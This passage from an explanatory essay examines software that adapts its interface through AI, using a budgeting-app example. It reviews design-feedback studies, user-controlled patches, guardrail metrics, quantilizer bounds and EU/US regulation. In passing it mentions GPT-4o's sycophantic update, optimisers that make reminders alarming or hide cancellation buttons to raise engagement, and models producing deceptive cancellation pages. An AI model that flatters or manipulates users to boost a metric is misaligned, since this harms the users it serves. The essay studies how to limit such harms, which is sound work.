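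Designers can notice faults that users miss. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked 21 designers to respond to generated screens in four ways, spending the same time on each. Two of these ways were kinds of comment, which a language model followed to revise the screen. The team then trained reward models on pairs of better and worse screens, and used the reward models to train a model that writes interfaces. To check the pairs, researchers picked the better screen without knowing which one the designer had preferred.

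| Type of feedback | Screens or pairs covered | Researchers agreed with the designer | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two screens | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worse |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% | No gain |
| Comments attached to marks drawn on the screen | 181 | 63.6% | Largest gain |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% | Gain |

Rankings were by far the quickest to collect and the least useful. They resemble the feedback that adaptive software usually gets, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two versions. The agreement figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because it is easier to tell a repaired screen from its original than to choose between two screens of similar quality. Six members of the research team judged the trained models' output from screenshots. The study therefore supports using richer feedback to improve how a screen looks, but it did not test whether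 the screens were easier to use. Designers also don't know what an individual user is saving for.

### Giving users control over changes

If users decide how their software changes, the software does not have to infer their goals. *Malleable software* (Litt, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), an essay from the independent research lab Ink & Switch, argues that people should be able to reshape their software with little effort. Its proposals include a gradual path from small adjustments to programming, and small tools that work on shared data in place of closed apps. The lab does not expect AI coding alone to make this possible while apps keep their code and data locked away. In a malleable budgeting app, the woman saving for a deposit could delete the streak counter and put her savings target at the top, even if that reduced her sessions per week.

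The lab's evidence comes largely from its own prototypes. Most people may also not want to do this work, just as few Office users customised their toolbars. Language models reduce the effort, but one DITTO user who thought three tabs could be merged was still "too lazy to edit that".

Companies may also refuse to open up their apps. Qiu, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Quilt*, show how users could change an app without the company's help. An AI agent explores the app by looking at the screen and clicking, and records where the controls are. A coding agent then writes a patch, a small interface that sits on top of the app and passes the user's actions to it without changing its code. One patch covers the send button in the messaging program Slack with a copy that waits before sending or asks for confirmation. Another lets people hide parts of PowerPoint by scribbling over them.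 A user of the budgeting app could cover its streak counter in the same way.

Qiu and colleagues demonstrated patches for five programs but did not test them with users, and they do not consider the system ready for ordinary people. Building a patch takes several rounds with a coding agent, each of which can last tens of minutes. Patches can also expose private data, since some must watch the screen continuously and all contain code that an AI wrote. A patch needs the app to keep the window size and layout it had when the agent explored it, so an adaptive app that rearranged itself every week would keep breaking its users' patches. Covering the streak counter also would not stop the company from optimising for sessions.

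A simpler form of control is to show users each change and let them undo it. If the budgeting app moves a button and its user spends an extra six seconds finding it ten times a week, an undo that takes 15 seconds saves that much time within two days. An undo also gives the company clearer evidence of a mistake than a drop in sessions would.

However, leaving a change in place is not clear evidence of approval, because users may not have noticed it or may not think it worth the trouble to reverse. This makes the default important. Fimo's agents go ahead if nobody responds by a deadline, whereas an app could keep the old screen until the user accepts the new one. Asking about every small change would be tiresome, so it makes sense to ask only about changes that would disrupt a habit, such as moving the bank balance. An undo button also cannot reverse habits that users have formed over months.

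### Limiting what may vary

Designers can stop the software from changing some parts of an app. They might fix the position of the bank balance and the button for closing an account, cap reminders at two a week, and let the software rearrange everything else. This protects habits that depend on a predictable screen, and stops the software from keeping users by hiding the way to close an account. But the software will still optimise whatever it can change, so if it can send only two reminders a week, it may make them more alarming.

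Fixed rules are harder to write when a model generates every screen, because no designer will see most of the results. In *GUIDE*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that even a list of approved components can exclude a good custom design and still allow bad combinations of approved parts. GUIDE learns the limits from a designer instead. It generates eight versions of a screen, and the designer picks one and edits it. GUIDE then adds the result to its reference screens, revises its written guidelines and updates a model that scores how well new screens fit. Once the designer has finished, GUIDE generates eight candidates for each request and uses the highest-scoring one.

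The scoring model converts each screen into a list of numbers that represents its style, then compares a new screen with the average of the reference screens. The team trained it on screens from 40 apps and tested it on others. Given two screens, it correctly identified the one from the same app as the references 91.3% of the time, compared with 94.7% for a commercial language model. When the team blended one app's style into another's to different degrees, the scoring model picked the closer match 72.7% of the time.

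Twelve people with design experience then used GUIDE to extend existing apps. They compared new screens from the system before and after they had trained it, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained version 62% of the time. Since the judges had trained it themselves, this is evidence that GUIDE learned something of what each designer wanted, but no end users took part. GUIDE also does not guarantee a limit on adaptation, because the software uses the best of eight candidates even if all eight fit poorly. A streak counter could also score very well if it had the right colours and typeface.

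Users can set limits of this kind too. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Maru*, describe a system that generates a new interface for each request but keeps the structure its user has built up. It stores four kinds of rule:

- how the user groups things, such as flats by neighbourhood
- what belongs under what, such as evidence about safety under each flat
- what matters most, such as being close to work
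- what the user's own terms mean, such as "affordable" for a rent under $1,800

When a user says that distance to work matters more than price, or sorts the list that way, this creates a rule that applies to later screens. The layout may change from a map to a table, but the neighbourhoods and the meaning of "affordable" stay the same. Users can inspect and edit the rules, though 97% of the rules they created came from ordinary requests and clicks.

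In a study with 12 people, approval of the generated interfaces fell from 74% to 61% over a session with Maru, and from 71% to 33% without stored rules. Storing rules seems to prevent much of the decline, at least within a session. The rules got in the way when people moved on to a different part of their task, or when outdated rules had accumulated. A budgeting app that still grouped spending by flatmate after its user had moved out would have the same problem. Such rules need a way to expire, but if the software decides when, it is again inferring what the user wants.

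### Guardrail metrics

Even with good evidence and sensible limits, strong optimisation can improve the signal in ways that don't serve the goal. A guardrail metric is a measure that the software does not optimise but that must not get worse when a change is released. The budgeting app could optimise for more sessions but reject any design that lowers monthly savings or leads more people to switch off notifications. Guardrail metrics work best for known side effects. OpenAI had no such measure for sycophancy when it approved its GPT-4o update. Meta's ceiling on win rates is a related safeguard.

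A guardrail can fail because its measure is too noisy. Suppose the company tests a redesign on 5,000 users, half of whom keep the old version, and users' monthly savings typically differ from the average by £300. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups' average savings is about £17. If the redesign really lowers savings by £10 a month, a rule that blocks only statistically significant drops would let it through about 78% of the time.

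It would be safer for the company to release a design only if the margin of error rules out a loss of more than £5. But even if the two groups saved exactly the same amount, the company would need about 28,000 users in each group to meet this standard. A small company would have to reject nearly every design or choose a less noisy measure, which may be further from the goal.

Losses too small to make a release fail the test can add up over many releases, so the company also needs to compare new versions with the original, for example by keeping a holdout group of users on it.

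### Choosing a good design instead of the best one

Guardrails cover only harms that somebody has thought to measure. *Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposed a weaker form of optimisation that also limits harms nobody has identified. A quantiliser picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of designs generated by a process people already consider acceptably safe, rather than always taking the design with the highest score.

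Suppose a company's human designers produce 10,000 home screens, and ten of them (0.1%) harm users in a way the company cannot detect. If one of the ten brings the most sessions, software that maximises sessions will choose it. A quantiliser with q = 5% picks at random from the 500 screens that bring the most sessions. In the worst case, all ten harmful screens are among them, and the chance of picking one is 10/500, or 2%.

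The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let g(x) be the probability that the ordinary process produces design x, and h(x) the harm that the design does, which is zero or more. A quantiliser picks a design from the best fraction with probability g(x)/q, and never picks any other. The probability of picking x is therefore at most g(x)/q for every design, so

expected harm ≤ sum over all designs of [g(x)/q × h(x)] = ordinary expected harm / q

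With an ordinary rate of 0.1% and q = 5%, this gives 0.001/0.05 = 2%, without anyone having to know which designs are harmful or why.

The choice of q matters a great deal. In the earlier reminder example, the scoring system gave its highest scores to the 2% of drafts that were bad. The table shows what happens if the app picks at random from the best-scoring drafts.

| Fraction of drafts it picks from (q) | 100% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
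|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad reminders | 2% | 4% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Average true acceptability | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

In this worst case, the harm equals the bound. Picking from the top half gives better reminders than picking at random from all of them, but picking from the top 5% already gives worse ones.

The bound is useful only if the ordinary process is safe. In the study by Chen, Shen and colleagues, about half of the shop components were deceptive even when the instructions included no business aims. Dividing that rate by 5% gives more than 100%, so the bound would offer no protection. The company must also keep the ordinary designs separate from the software's choices. If the designs chosen in each round became the ordinary designs for the next, the bound could rise from 2% to 40% in a single step.

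The calculation also treats harm as a property of one design. An alarming message that does no damage when sent once may do a lot if the software sends it to everybody every week. Repeated choices also add to the risk. Over 26 independent picks, each with a 2% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful design is about 41%, compared with 2.6% for 26 ordinary designs. If harm arises only from a particular combination of two picks, the company must divide by q twice, which multiplies the ordinary risk by 400.

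Users also lose some of the benefit of optimisation. If scores follow a bell curve, designs in the top 5% average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10,000 typically reaches about 3.9. Taylor's result is a mathematical proof and does not provide a way to find a safe set of ordinary designs for a real product.

### Legal rules for software that changes

Regulators face a similar problem when they approve software that will later change. Existing rules mostly apply to particular kinds of product, and few would cover the budgeting app.

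| Rule | Products it reaches | Would it cover the budgeting app? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | AI for listed uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI safety components in regulated products such as machinery | Only if the app assesses people's creditworthiness or has another listed use |
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | All AI systems on the EU market | Yes, if it uses AI |
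| US change control plans | Medical devices that contain AI | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, duties on systemic risks | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | No |
| California's SB 976 | Services that show personalised feeds of users' posts to children | No |

The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so software can count as AI whether or not it keeps learning. Providers of high-risk systems must show that a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. They must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which means an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the requirements, or a change to the purpose for which it was assessed. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider defined them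 in advance and included them in the original assessment. A provider could describe in advance how a credit-scoring model will retrain each month, but would struggle to do the same for a coding agent that may add any feature.

For high-risk systems that continue to learn, Article 15 requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applicants, for instance, never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so a mistaken rejection can count as evidence for similar rejections later. The article covers only some of the problems with adaptive software, because it concerns biased outputs and does not mention changes in users' habits or wishes.

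These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, and the design of adaptive software may well change that much.

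The Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The budgeting app might break the ban by frightening people into ruinous financial decisions. A false warning that only brings somebody back for an extra visit would probably not cause enough harm to break it.

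In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to a medical device together with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts: the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that detects eye disease might plan to retrain it on images from a new camera and release the update only if accuracy stays above a stated level. Changes that follow the approved plan need no new application as long as the device keeps its intended use. This approach suits adaptation with a measurable medical outcome, but would not suit software whose purpose is open to interpretation or whose changes nobody can describe in advance.

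Regulators and lawmakers acting against addictive design focus on features that keep people using a product. In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and found that TikTok had not properly assessed how these might harm users' well-being. TikTok may contest the finding before a final decision. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, restricts personalised feeds and night-time notifications for children unless a parent agrees. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of the law. Rules that target particular features are easier to enforce than a general ban on addictive software, but optimising software for engagement may produce substitutes that the rules don't cover.

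General consumer law covers many more products, including the budgeting app if it charges a subscription. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. Companies that let a language model write their cancellation pages risk similar claims, because models often make these pages deceptive.
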